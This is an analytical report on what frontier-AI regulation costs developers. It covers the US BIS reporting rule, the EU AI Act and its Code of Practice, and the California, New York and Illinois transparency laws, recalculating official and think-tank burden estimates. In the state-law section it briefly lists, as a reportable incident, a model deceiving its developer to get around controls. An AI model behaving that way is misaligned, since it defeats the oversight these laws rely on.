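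For comparison, BIS expected 1,000 companies to spend an average of 16 hours each on a one-time survey for its *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* of the microelectronics industry. It based this estimate on past experience and on feedback from companies in several industries. The survey consisted largely of drop-down menus and boxes to tick, and asked about matters such as finances and employment that companies already track. BIS evidently expected the AI reports to be harder, since its estimate of 83 hours is about five times as long, but it doesn't explain in the notice how it arrived at that figure.

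The total for the general clearance is even less informative, because it doesn't measure how long companies spent on past surveys. The August 2025 notice gives 28,000 respondents and 308,000 hours, the same numbers as the Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2016). They could stay the same because BIS treats the total as an allowance and subtracts each survey's expected hours from it, according to the microelectronics document.

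### What the estimate leaves out

BIS did not put a dollar value on the 5,000 hours. For the microelectronics survey, it used $41.50 an hour, which would make the AI reports cost about $14,000 per company instead of $50,000. That rate appears to cover only pay, although BIS added 35% for benefits when it estimated the cost of its own staff's time in the same document. The rate would also be far too low for senior AI researchers. If they did all the work and their time cost $500 an hour, the reports would cost each company about $167,000.

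The estimate also has no separate figure for set-up. In the first year, the developer has to decide who collects which information, set up secure storage for it and agree on who approves the answers. If that took 500 hours, first-year staff costs would rise from $50,000 to $125,000.

Outside fees could exceed staff costs. In June 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated the annual cost to the public of its general clearance at zero, alongside the 308,000 hours. BIS apparently excluded staff time and expected companies to buy nothing. An AI developer would probably want outside lawyers to review a document describing its security and its models' dangerous abilities before sending it to the government. If the lawyers charged $100,000 a year, their fees alone would be twice the estimated staff cost.

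BIS had good reason to leave out the cost of the safety tests. Companies had to report the results of tests they had carried out, but the rule didn't require new ones. White House guidance tells agencies to exclude from their estimates any work that companies do in the normal course of business, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018). But a test result that is good enough for an internal meeting may need a lot of explanation before an outsider can use it, and the estimate should include that extra work.

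### How reliable burden estimates are

GAO examined 200 burden estimates, the 50 largest from each of four agencies. The four did not include BIS's parent department. Of the 200 estimates, 76 gave no dollar value for respondents' time, although White House guidance required one. Of the 119 estimates for work that employees would do for an employer, 84 left out benefits such as insurance and paid leave. In one food-assistance programme, adding benefits would have raised the estimated cost of state employees' time by $118 million, or about a third.

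The arithmetic was often wrong too. A food-labelling rule gave two figures for the cost of keeping records, $192.9 million and $358.7 million, but its own assumptions implied $463.2 million. A health insurance estimate was more than 12 million hours too high. The Transportation Department left a 30-second task out of a vehicle inspection estimate, which made the total about 450,000 hours too low. Several layers of reviewers had approved these figures. BIS's microelectronics document has a similar but smaller error, giving its overhead as $57,100 in the text and $77,081 in the table that follows.

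Some of these errors made estimates too high and others made them too low, so GAO's findings don't justify assuming that an official estimate is too low or applying a standard correction to it. The findings also provide little evidence about the time each response takes, which is the hardest number to estimate, because GAO mostly checked whether agencies had done their sums correctly and consistently, not whether respondents had spent the predicted hours. When agencies had no data on the time per response, they relied on their staff's judgement. The Food and Drug Administration once assumed that a pharmacist would need five seconds to give a patient a medication guide. After one distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first, the agency raised its estimate 36-fold, to three minutes.

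That correction depended on someone in the industry giving a specific reason, which GAO found seldom happens. Of 161 requests that agencies opened for comment through the standard 60-day notice, only ten drew comments on the burden estimate.

### What the industry groups objected to

Three industry groups commented that the AI rule's estimate of 333 hours was too low, though none gave its own figure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, given the complexity of the information. The Chamber cited a survey of its members, and SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, cited its members' experience.

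The objection is plausible, especially given the Chamber's list of teams, but the associations gave no numbers, so it's impossible to tell from their objection whether the right figure is 500 hours or 5,000. They also had a reason to make the burden sound heavy, because they were asking BIS for less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted annual or semi-annual reports.

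If each report takes 83 hours regardless of how often it is due, semi-annual reporting would save a company $25,000 a year and annual reporting $37,500. Even if BIS's estimate were ten times too low, annual reporting would save at most $375,000 a year, and probably less, since each report would cover more changes.

Less frequent reporting would give the government less information. Each notice covers plans for the next six months, so two notices a year could still cover the whole year. With only one notice a year, in April, a developer could start a 90-day run in November and finish it by the end of January without telling BIS about it. Semi-annual reporting looks like the better compromise, although BIS would still learn late about runs that a developer planned and started between notices.

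CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30. The longer deadline would not reduce the hours much, but it would make the work easier to schedule around a model release, when the same experts are busiest. It would fit poorly with quarterly notices, because the answer, correction and clarification periods would then add up to 81 of the roughly 91 days in a quarter.

CCIA also asked that a company that had already reported a model or cluster, and had no new developments, only have to confirm that it was still operating. This would cost the government almost nothing. The Chamber asked whether a company would have to report the same cluster again every quarter. In its introduction to the rule, BIS promised a simple notification for companies with no changes, but the proposed legal text provided one only for companies with no reportable activities. Fixing that wording could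 have saved more work than any change to the reporting schedule, at least for companies whose clusters rarely change.

All three associations worried about leaks. They wanted BIS to state that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CCIA and SIIA objected to submitting the reports by email. BIS had said it would treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act. A more secure submission system would add some set-up cost for BIS and developers, but that cost would be small compared with the damage if someone stole a description of a developer's security.

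Some of the requested changes would have increased the work. SIIA wanted to allow open-ended answers so that companies could describe safety practices that don't fit a standard form. BIS says in its microelectronics document that open-ended questions typically take the most time. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argued for thresholds based on a model's performance instead of its training compute. Developers would then have to test a model to find out whether they had to report it, which takes much longer than counting operations. Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to expand the quarterly reports to give a more accurate picture of red-team results and safety practices, in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk.

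### Asking language models for the hours

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the rule and estimate the hours it would need to comply in the first year and in later years. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

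| Source of estimate | Hours per company per year | Cost at $150 an hour | Share of $10 billion annual compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $42,000 | 0.0004% |
| BIS total divided by 15 companies | 333 | $50,000 | 0.0005% |
| Grok | 380 | $57,000 | 0.0006% |
| BIS total divided by 5 companies | 1,000 | $150,000 | 0.0015% |
| Claude | 1,140 | $171,000 | 0.0017% |

The results for the BIS rule don't support Rinehart's conclusion that official figures are systematically too low, which also draws on two similar tests on California privacy rules. One model's estimate was 16% below the official average, another's was 14% above it, and only Claude's was much higher. The highest estimate was also four times the lowest, so the choice of model matters more than the gap between the official figure and either of the two lower estimates.

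The prompt is another weakness, because a model playing a compliance officer may list every task the job could involve, including work the company already does. Rinehart notes that Claude's answer had more categories of work than the others, particularly for training and technical evaluation, which may be why its total was so high. The models' answers may also not be independent of the official estimate. Grok's answer cited specific sections of the proposed rules, and a model with access to the whole notice would also have had the 5,000-hour figure. Rinehart reports one figure per model for this rule, so his results don't show how much the answers would change if he repeated or reworded the question.

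The biggest problem is that Rinehart had no observed cost to compare the answers with. He took the idea from Park and colleagues (2024), who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people on the basis of interviews and could check the simulations against what those people thought and did. Rinehart could compare his results only with official estimates, so when the two differed, he couldn't tell which was closer to the truth. In one of his California tests, economists who had talked to people in the industry estimated 120 hours, while Claude and Grok gave estimates between 400 and 580. The economists' estimate could have been too low, or the models' estimates too high.

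A better test would start with paperwork whose burden someone has already measured. According to GAO, the Internal Revenue Service surveys taxpayers every year about the time and money they spend on their returns. A researcher could ask the models to estimate those hours, repeat the question with different wording, and see how far off the answers were, provided the models hadn't already seen the survey results. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. The method takes little effort and is probably useful for listing tasks that an official estimate may have missed.

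Rinehart quotes Peko Wan, chief executive of the crypto payments company Pundi X, as giving a much higher estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Pundi X doesn't train frontier models, so it is unclear how she arrived at these figures, but even the top of her range is 0.008% of the reference developer's compute spending. The reports would have to take about 67,000 hours a year, 200 times the official average, to cost as much as a 1% slowdown of the main training run.

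### The January 2024 survey

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models the rule would cover. BIS later described the survey as a pilot for the rule. Some of the affected companies had already answered similar questions by the time BIS published its 5,000-hour estimate in September, so better evidence of how long reporting would take probably existed.

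SIIA's letter mentions survey questions about performance on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the circumstances in which a company would pause development or deployment, and the role of external evaluators. Several of these require judgement and careful wording, which supports the view that the reports would take longer than an ordinary industry survey.

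No record of how long companies spent on the survey seems to be public. BIS has apparently not published how many companies answered or how many hours they spent, and it didn't say in its September notice whether it used the survey in making its estimate. The trade associations didn't supply the hours either, though their members may have known them. BIS could have obtained them by asking at the end of the survey how long it had taken to complete.

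## An estimate of compliance cost under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than the US proposal did, because developers of the largest models must test them and manage their risks as well as report on them. The most detailed public estimate of the cost appears to be *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023), by The Future Society, an AI policy think tank. It put the cost at about €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model. That was 1.34% of the investment in the smallest model it considered and 0.07% of the investment in the largest. The EU institutions were still negotiating the law at the time, so the estimate is for a draft that differs from the duties now in force.

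### The estimate line by line

The draft, Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 text, would have required developers of general-purpose models to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system (written procedures for ensuring that a company's work meets the rules). The Future Society chose this text because it was the most demanding one under negotiation. It estimated the cost of three items for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

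Internal evaluation costs an estimated €362,500, which pays five extra employees to work on the model for three months. Three are operations and legal staff who each earn €200,000 a year, or €150,000 in total for the three months. The other two are researchers who attack the model to find its flaws. They each earn €424,906 a year, a salary taken from an Anthropic job advertisement, or about €212,500 in total for the same period.

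*External evaluation, €101,162.* Outside experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day, or about €27,600 in total. The developer's employees spend one and a half person-months helping them, which costs about €34,400, and the evaluation firm charges a flat €30,000 for everything else. One evaluation therefore costs about €92,000. One model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation, so the expected cost is 1.1 times that amount.

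*Documentation and quality management, €360,000.* The quality management system accounts for €330,000 and the technical documentation for €30,000.

The three items add up to a compliance cost of €823,662, equal to 1.36% of the €60.7 million investment in the model. That investment is made up of €41.4 million for staff, €13.5 million for AI chips, €5.8 million for other hardware and €0.1 million for electricity. The Future Society published a figure of 1.34% because it divided the compliance cost by the sum of the investment and the compliance cost.

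### Why the share falls as models grow

At 10^26 FLOP, compliance costs €1.41 million, 72% more than at 10^24. The investment grows 33-fold, to €2.0 billion.

Compliance cost grows slowly because internal evaluation takes only a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 5.3 months at 10^26 FLOP. The cost of external evaluation rises to €410,201 because it takes three months instead of one and nine in ten models fail the first time. Documentation and quality management cost the same at every size. The investment grows quickly because hardware and electricity costs rise in proportion to compute. Hardware makes up about a third of the investment in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one.

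The Future Society charged the full purchase price of the training hardware to a single model. For GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, it counted 25,000 A100 chips at $12,500 each, or $312.5 million. It argued that raising the capital is the real obstacle for a developer, and that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough to rent for such a run. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic now rent nearly all of their hardware. A developer that does buy chips can also reuse them for other models.

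A 90-day training run would use up about 5% of the life of hardware that lasts five years. Counting only 5% of the hardware cost, instead of the full cost, reduces the investment at 10^26 FLOP from €2.0 billion to about €146 million and raises the compliance share from 0.07% to 1.0%. At 10^24 FLOP, where hardware is a smaller part of the investment, the share rises only to 1.9%. Most of the apparent advantage of large models therefore comes from counting the full cost of the hardware.

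The staff figure also lowers the percentages for small models. The Future Society assumed staff costs of half OpenAI's 2022 total for models of every size. A company that trains a 10^24 FLOP model today probably has a much smaller team. If its staff costs were a tenth of the assumed amount, its compliance share would be 3.5%.

### How sensitive the euro figures are

Little evidence supports the rule that evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. The Future Society reasoned that more capable models are harder to predict and described the resulting durations as consistent with observed practice. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact rate. If evaluation time doubled with each tenfold increase, internal evaluation at 10^26 FLOP would take a year, and the compliance share would be 0.11% instead of 0.07%. Evaluation time would have to grow almost as fast as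 compute to change the conclusion. If it grew as fast, compliance would cost about €37 million at 10^26 FLOP, or 1.9% of the investment.

A bigger weakness is that the estimate includes salaries and fees but no compute for running the tests. If the evaluators used 1,000 chips at $2 an hour for 5.3 months, the chips would cost about $7.8 million, five times the whole compliance bill for the 10^26 model. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delay, although evaluation could hold up a release for months if it came after training.

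The Future Society's estimate leaves out safety work that companies were already doing. It adds five evaluators to the testing teams that, it says, all the affected companies had already set up. This is the right baseline for companies with such teams, but others may have less in place. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. If a company had to hire a 20-person safety team at €300,000 each, its added cost would rise by €6 million a year. For one 10^25 FLOP model, compliance would then cost 3.0% of the investment instead of 0.42%.

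The Future Society was also arguing for a policy. In the same document, it recommended stricter binding requirements than those under negotiation for models of 10^24 FLOP, and said these would not hinder innovation. Counting the chips in full helped its case, but several other choices worked against it, such as using San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times the European level. It called its arithmetic "back-of-the-envelope" and published its assumptions, so outsiders can test them.

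### The dispute over quality-management costs

The largest purchase in the estimate for the smaller model is the €330,000 quality management system, a price that had already been disputed. It matches the top of a range in a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners produced for the European Commission in 2020. The study covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that decides school admissions.

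Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a small business with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. He worked at the Center for Data Innovation, which later opposed the compute threshold in the US proposal. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the team that did the original study, said he had probably added the €330,000 for setting up a quality management system to the €71,400 for a year's upkeep. It also said that a company would bear the full cost only if it didn't already have such a system.

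The Commission agreed. An official told Tech Monitor that a company starting from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case", since most of the companies concerned already needed such systems under product safety law. The Commission's own assessment left the cost out, and staff said that including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*. The estimated cost of the requirement is therefore either €400,000 or nothing, depending on whether the company is assumed to have such a system already.

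Both figures can be right. Suppose the rule covers four companies, three of which already have a system. Running four systems from scratch would cost about €1.6 million in the first year, but the law adds only €400,000, all paid by the company without a system. The average added cost is €100,000, an amount that no company actually pays. Mueller argued that such costs would protect established firms from newcomers, and an average hides that effect.

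He also told Tech Monitor that if companies already did what the law required, there was less need for the law. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. A rule adds little cost for a company that already follows it, but also little benefit, unless the company would otherwise have stopped. An analyst who excludes the cost of existing practices should therefore exclude their benefit too.

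According to CEPS, Mueller probably reached his €31 billion estimate by applying a 17% compliance cost to all investment in AI, even though the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Mueller called the 10% arbitrary and said that up to 35% of the economy was exposed. But even at 35%, the estimate would fall to about €11 billion, and at 10% to about €3 billion. Both figures would be lower still because companies already meet some of the requirements, and the 17% is for a company that meets none.

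The Future Society's estimate mixes two baselines. It assumes that a developer already has a team testing its models but has no quality management system, and it adds the full cost of a new system to each model. If the developer already has such a system, the estimated compliance cost for the 10^24 FLOP model falls from €824,000 to €494,000, or 0.8% of the investment.

### Changing only the total

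The percentage depends more on which total compliance costs are compared with than on any of these corrections. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. Their figures exclude staff, experiments and buying chips. Converted to dollars at about $1.08 to the euro, The Future Society's estimates of compliance costs are 15% of the $7 million and 2.2% of the $70 million.

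| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share of investment, chips counted in full | Share of investment, 5% of hardware cost counted | Share of the final run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82 million | 1.34% | 1.9% | 127% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.98 million | 0.42% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Complying would cost 127% as much as the training compute for a 10^24 FLOP run, assuming that compute costs $0.7 million, a tenth as much as for a 10^25 FLOP run. This is a problem for The Future Society's recommendation of stricter rules at 10^24 FLOP, where it found the cost negligible.

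The last column probably overstates the burden. Heim and Koessler call their price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip "rather optimistic", and $70 million would buy 10^26 FLOP only if the chips ran at about 72% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers. Real runs usually reach 20% to 60%. At the price and speed assumed for the reference developer, 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million, and the compliance share is 0.7% at that scale and 4.8% at 10^25 FLOP.

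The full investment is the right comparison for judging whether compliance costs would keep a new company out of the market, provided the company has to buy its chips. A company that can raise €2 billion can find another €1.4 million. An established developer deciding whether to train one more model already has its staff and hardware, so the compute cost of the extra run is the better comparison. A 15% surcharge on that cost might make the developer drop a marginal project. For all of a company's models together, annual spending or revenue is still the better comparison.

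### The duties that now apply

Under the final Act, all providers of general-purpose models must meet documentation and copyright rules, with some exceptions for open-source models. The safety duties start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, where a developer must notify the Commission. The Future Society counted two models above that level in December 2023. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) reports about 33 by July 2025, although the drafters of the detailed rules had expected those rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time.

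Those detailed rules are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. Developers can comply with the Act in other ways, but regulators presume that those who follow the Code are complying. The table compares the Code with the draft article, drawing on a measure-by-measure summary, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

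| Subject | Draft article priced in 2023 | Code of Practice for models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests during development, with independent experts | Full risk assessment before release and after major changes, with lighter tests in between |
| Outside evaluators | Involvement in testing | Free access after release, including to versions with few safeguards |
| Company documents | Quality management system | Safety framework, reviewed at least once a year |
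| Model documents | Technical documentation | Technical documentation and a safety report on each model |
| Incidents | No reporting duty | Reports to regulators by fixed deadlines |
| Security | "Appropriate" cybersecurity | Digital and physical protection until public release or retirement |

The Future Society described its 2023 estimate as an upper bound on what the Act's rules for general-purpose models could cost, but it now looks as if it could be too low. The draft was stricter in some respects, since it applied to smaller models and required a quality management system. But the Code adds work that continues for as long as the model is in use, and the estimate does not include incident reports, monitoring after release or security.

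The paperwork for incidents is probably affordable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer has 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on severity. It must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that took 12 weeks to resolve might need a first report, two updates and a final report. At 80 hours each for the first and final reports and 20 for each update, the total is 200 hours, or $30,000 at $150 an hour. Ten such incidents a year would keep one person busy full time. The two-day deadline, which applies to incidents affecting critical infrastructure, may be harder to meet than one would expect from the hours, because someone who understands the model must be available at any time.

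Security could cost far more, but much of that cost belongs in the baseline, because a company that has spent $1 billion on a training run has its own reasons to stop anyone from stealing the result.

How much of the rest is new depends on the company. Prović, who works at the Commission's AI Office, notes that the safety framework resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, with added detail such as risk thresholds set in advance. But CSET judged that the Code's safety and security chapter sets a risk management standard "far beyond current industry practices". Both views can be right if companies had written the policies but did less testing and risk analysis than the Code calls for.

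### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

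Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models above the safety threshold. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers received no safety questions because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. A count of formal requests would leave out the staff time spent on those informal conversations.

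A fine is a cost of breaking the law and doesn't belong in an estimate of compliance cost, but the risk of one affects how much a careful company spends on complying. For the reference developer, with about $18 billion of revenue, the maximum fine of 3% of revenue is about $540 million. An extra $1 million of legal review would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that fine by 0.2 percentage points. Companies may therefore spend well above the required minimum, particularly in the first years, when nobody knows how strictly the Commission will interpret the rules.

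### What newer cost evidence exists

Neither the Commission nor any company that signed the Code appears to have published what these duties cost. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" but gave no figure. The €31 billion figure from 2021 reappears in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece by a trade association's director (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), but the piece is about makers of machinery and medical devices, not developers of general-purpose models. There is also no evidence yet from the high-risk rules behind the 2021 dispute, because EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

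The closest thing to a newer estimate is in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a review of the December 2024 draft by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. He wrote that a company already taking reasonable steps against major risks would need at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. He allowed that the number could be higher, but "certainly not several dozen". This is one informed person's judgement, and he does not break it down by task.

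Brundage made an exception for the draft's target for engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's full abilities during the most important safety tests. The target was 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. That project might be the next frontier model, with hundreds of people working on it, so Brundage thought a company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or cut back its other work. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped such numerical targets. The 75% target could have cost more than all the other duties combined, which is a good reason to be wary of any estimate made before the text is final.

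He also worried about duplicated paperwork. Companies already publish long "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, and he wanted the EU to accept these with a short supplement. Requiring separate documents would make experts spend time rewriting information that was already public.

### The cost to the reference developer

At $300,000 each, Brundage's three employees would cost the reference developer $900,000 a year, or 0.009% of its annual compute spending. The Future Society's method gives a cost of about $1.7 million for the main training run of 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.17% of the cost of the run. This estimate includes 6.4 months of internal evaluation.

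Brundage counted staff for a whole company, while The Future Society counted them for each model, so the two estimates are less alike than they look. If the developer released ten models of that size in a year, The Future Society's method would require about 27 years of staff time for internal evaluation alone, nine times Brundage's figure. The total would be about $17 million, or $13.5 million if all ten models shared one quality management system. That is slightly more than a 1% slowdown of the main run would cost, but still below 0.2% of annual compute spending. The true figure is probably well below this, because a developer would rarely release ten models that large in a year, and related models can share many of their tests.

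A developer deciding whether to sell in Europe would compare the compliance cost with its European revenue. If Europe brought in a tenth of the reference developer's revenue, or $1.8 billion, even a cost of $17 million would be less than 1% of that revenue. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions just to avoid the Act, because training is so expensive.

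The compute for testing could change these figures more than any correction to the staff hours. Using 1,000 chips for 6.4 months would cost the developer about $9.3 million per model, over five times the $1.7 million for everything else. The Act adds only the cost of tests the developer would not otherwise have run, but developers don't publish how much compute they use for safety testing.

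## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

A developer that sells its models across the United States also has to comply with state laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays some duties until 2028. All three require developers to publish and report how they manage catastrophic risks, but largely let developers choose which tests to run. The laws share most of their wording, so complying with all three should cost much less than three times the cost of complying with one.

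### Who the laws cover and what they require

The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The reference developer easily exceeds both limits. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that only a few companies currently do, but that the number could grow rapidly by 2030. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law covers.

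The count of operations includes the original training run and any later training or other material changes. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or discarded experiments. New York's original text also covered some models trained to imitate a frontier model, but lawmakers removed that provision in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer that already counts its operations for the EU should therefore have little extra to count.

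The table lists the main duties of a large developer. It draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is from before final passage, so the signed act may differ in some details.

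| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, from 2028, reviewed yearly |
| Report at each release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Notice of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
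| Notice of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Keeping unredacted documents | Five years | Five years | Five years, and longer for audit reports |
| Ownership statement and state fee | No | Statement every two years | Statement every year |
| Anonymous reporting channel for staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

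The safety framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

The release report, due by the day of release, gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises the developer's risk assessments. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer explains in its framework what it treats as a substantial modification, so it has some control over how often it has to write one.

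Incident notices should be rare because the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers will probably spend most of their effort deciding whether less serious events qualify.

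### What large developers already did

New York's legislators wrote in the amended act that major developers already published safety frameworks as standard practice, but they wanted a law because some developers gave too little information or gave it inconsistently. Developers also publish system cards, and all three laws accept a system card as the release report if it contains the required information. The law firm Cooley expects existing cards to satisfy many of the Illinois disclosure requirements (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

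For a company that already publishes both documents, the added work is mainly the quarterly summaries, incident notices, ownership statements and, in Illinois, audits. A developer that breaks its own framework also now risks a fine, rather than just the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary promise. Lawyers will therefore want to check every sentence of the framework, and they may prefer vague promises to specific ones.

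The fines are small for a frontier developer. The highest is $3 million, less than the cost of seven hours of the reference developer's main run, while the maximum EU fine would be about $540 million. The state fines therefore give a company much less reason than the EU fine does to spend far more than the minimum on compliance, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could do more damage than the fine.

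Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence that the law is cheap to follow, because a company that already does most of what a law requires benefits when its competitors have to do the same. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and CCIA opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Lawmakers had already made the bill less costly for developers by removing audits that would have begun in 2030, limiting some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

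### An estimate of the hours for New York

In June 2025, Rinehart used language models to estimate the hours of work needed to comply with the RAISE Act, much as he had for the federal reporting rule, and published the results in City Journal as *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000 and each later year $42,000 to $240,000. Even the highest figure is 0.004% of the reference developer's annual compute spending, or the cost of 55 minutes of its main run.

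He again had no observed costs to check the answers against, and this time he was also estimating the cost of a different law from the current one. The text he described required regular independent audits, five years of detailed testing records and whistleblower protections, and it banned the release of "unreasonably" risky models. The amended act has none of these provisions, and the only records it requires a developer to keep are unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. Cooley attributes the removal of the audits to the 2026 amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes it to an earlier amendment.

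The amended act also has duties that Rinehart didn't list, including the quarterly summaries of internal risks, the ownership statement and the fee. He published no breakdown by task, so his total can't be adjusted for these changes. Audits and test records could easily account for much of the work the old text required, so his upper figure is probably too high for the staff time the amended act requires.

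He also argued that some duties were redundant, questioning why a developer whose model had passed an independent audit should have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness before releasing it. New York has since dropped both the audit and the reasonableness standard. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, had argued that it would change little for most AI companies and would mainly stop them from abandoning their safety plans when doing so was profitable. Both men could have been right about the original bill, since a company that already tests its models carefully may still need many hours to prove it to an auditor.

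### Adding a second and a third law

Suppose the reference developer already complies with SB 53 when New York's law takes effect, and then has to comply with the Illinois law. The table gives a rough budget for its staff time once all the duties apply, excluding the Illinois audit. The hours are assumptions and include the first version of each document and ten release reports a year.

| Work | California | Added by New York | Added by Illinois |
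|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 600 | 80 | 20 |
| Release reports | 400 | 20 | 100 |
| Quarterly summaries | 240 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff reporting channel | 150 | 0 | 20 |
| Ownership statement | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Incident handling | 300 | 920 | 20 |
| **Total hours** | **1,690** | **1,080** | **200** |
| **Cost at $150 an hour** | **$253,500** | **$162,000** | **$30,000** |

Complying with all three laws together takes the developer 2,970 hours and costs about $446,000. Doing everything separately for each state would take 6,940 hours and cost about $1.04 million. Adding up separate estimates for the three laws would therefore overstate the cost by more than half a million dollars.

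A developer can easily reuse its documents across the three states because the frameworks cover the same ten subjects and the laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy the other two states. Illinois requires the summaries in the release report to be machine-readable, which mostly takes a one-time change to how the developer publishes them.

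The incident deadlines account for 920 of the 1,080 hours that New York adds. If staff discover a possible incident on a Friday evening, California's 15-day period includes ten working days, while New York's 72-hour period includes only Monday. The developer therefore needs people who can investigate at weekends. The budget assumes a technical expert and a lawyer, each paid for four hours of standby on 115 weekend days and holidays a year.

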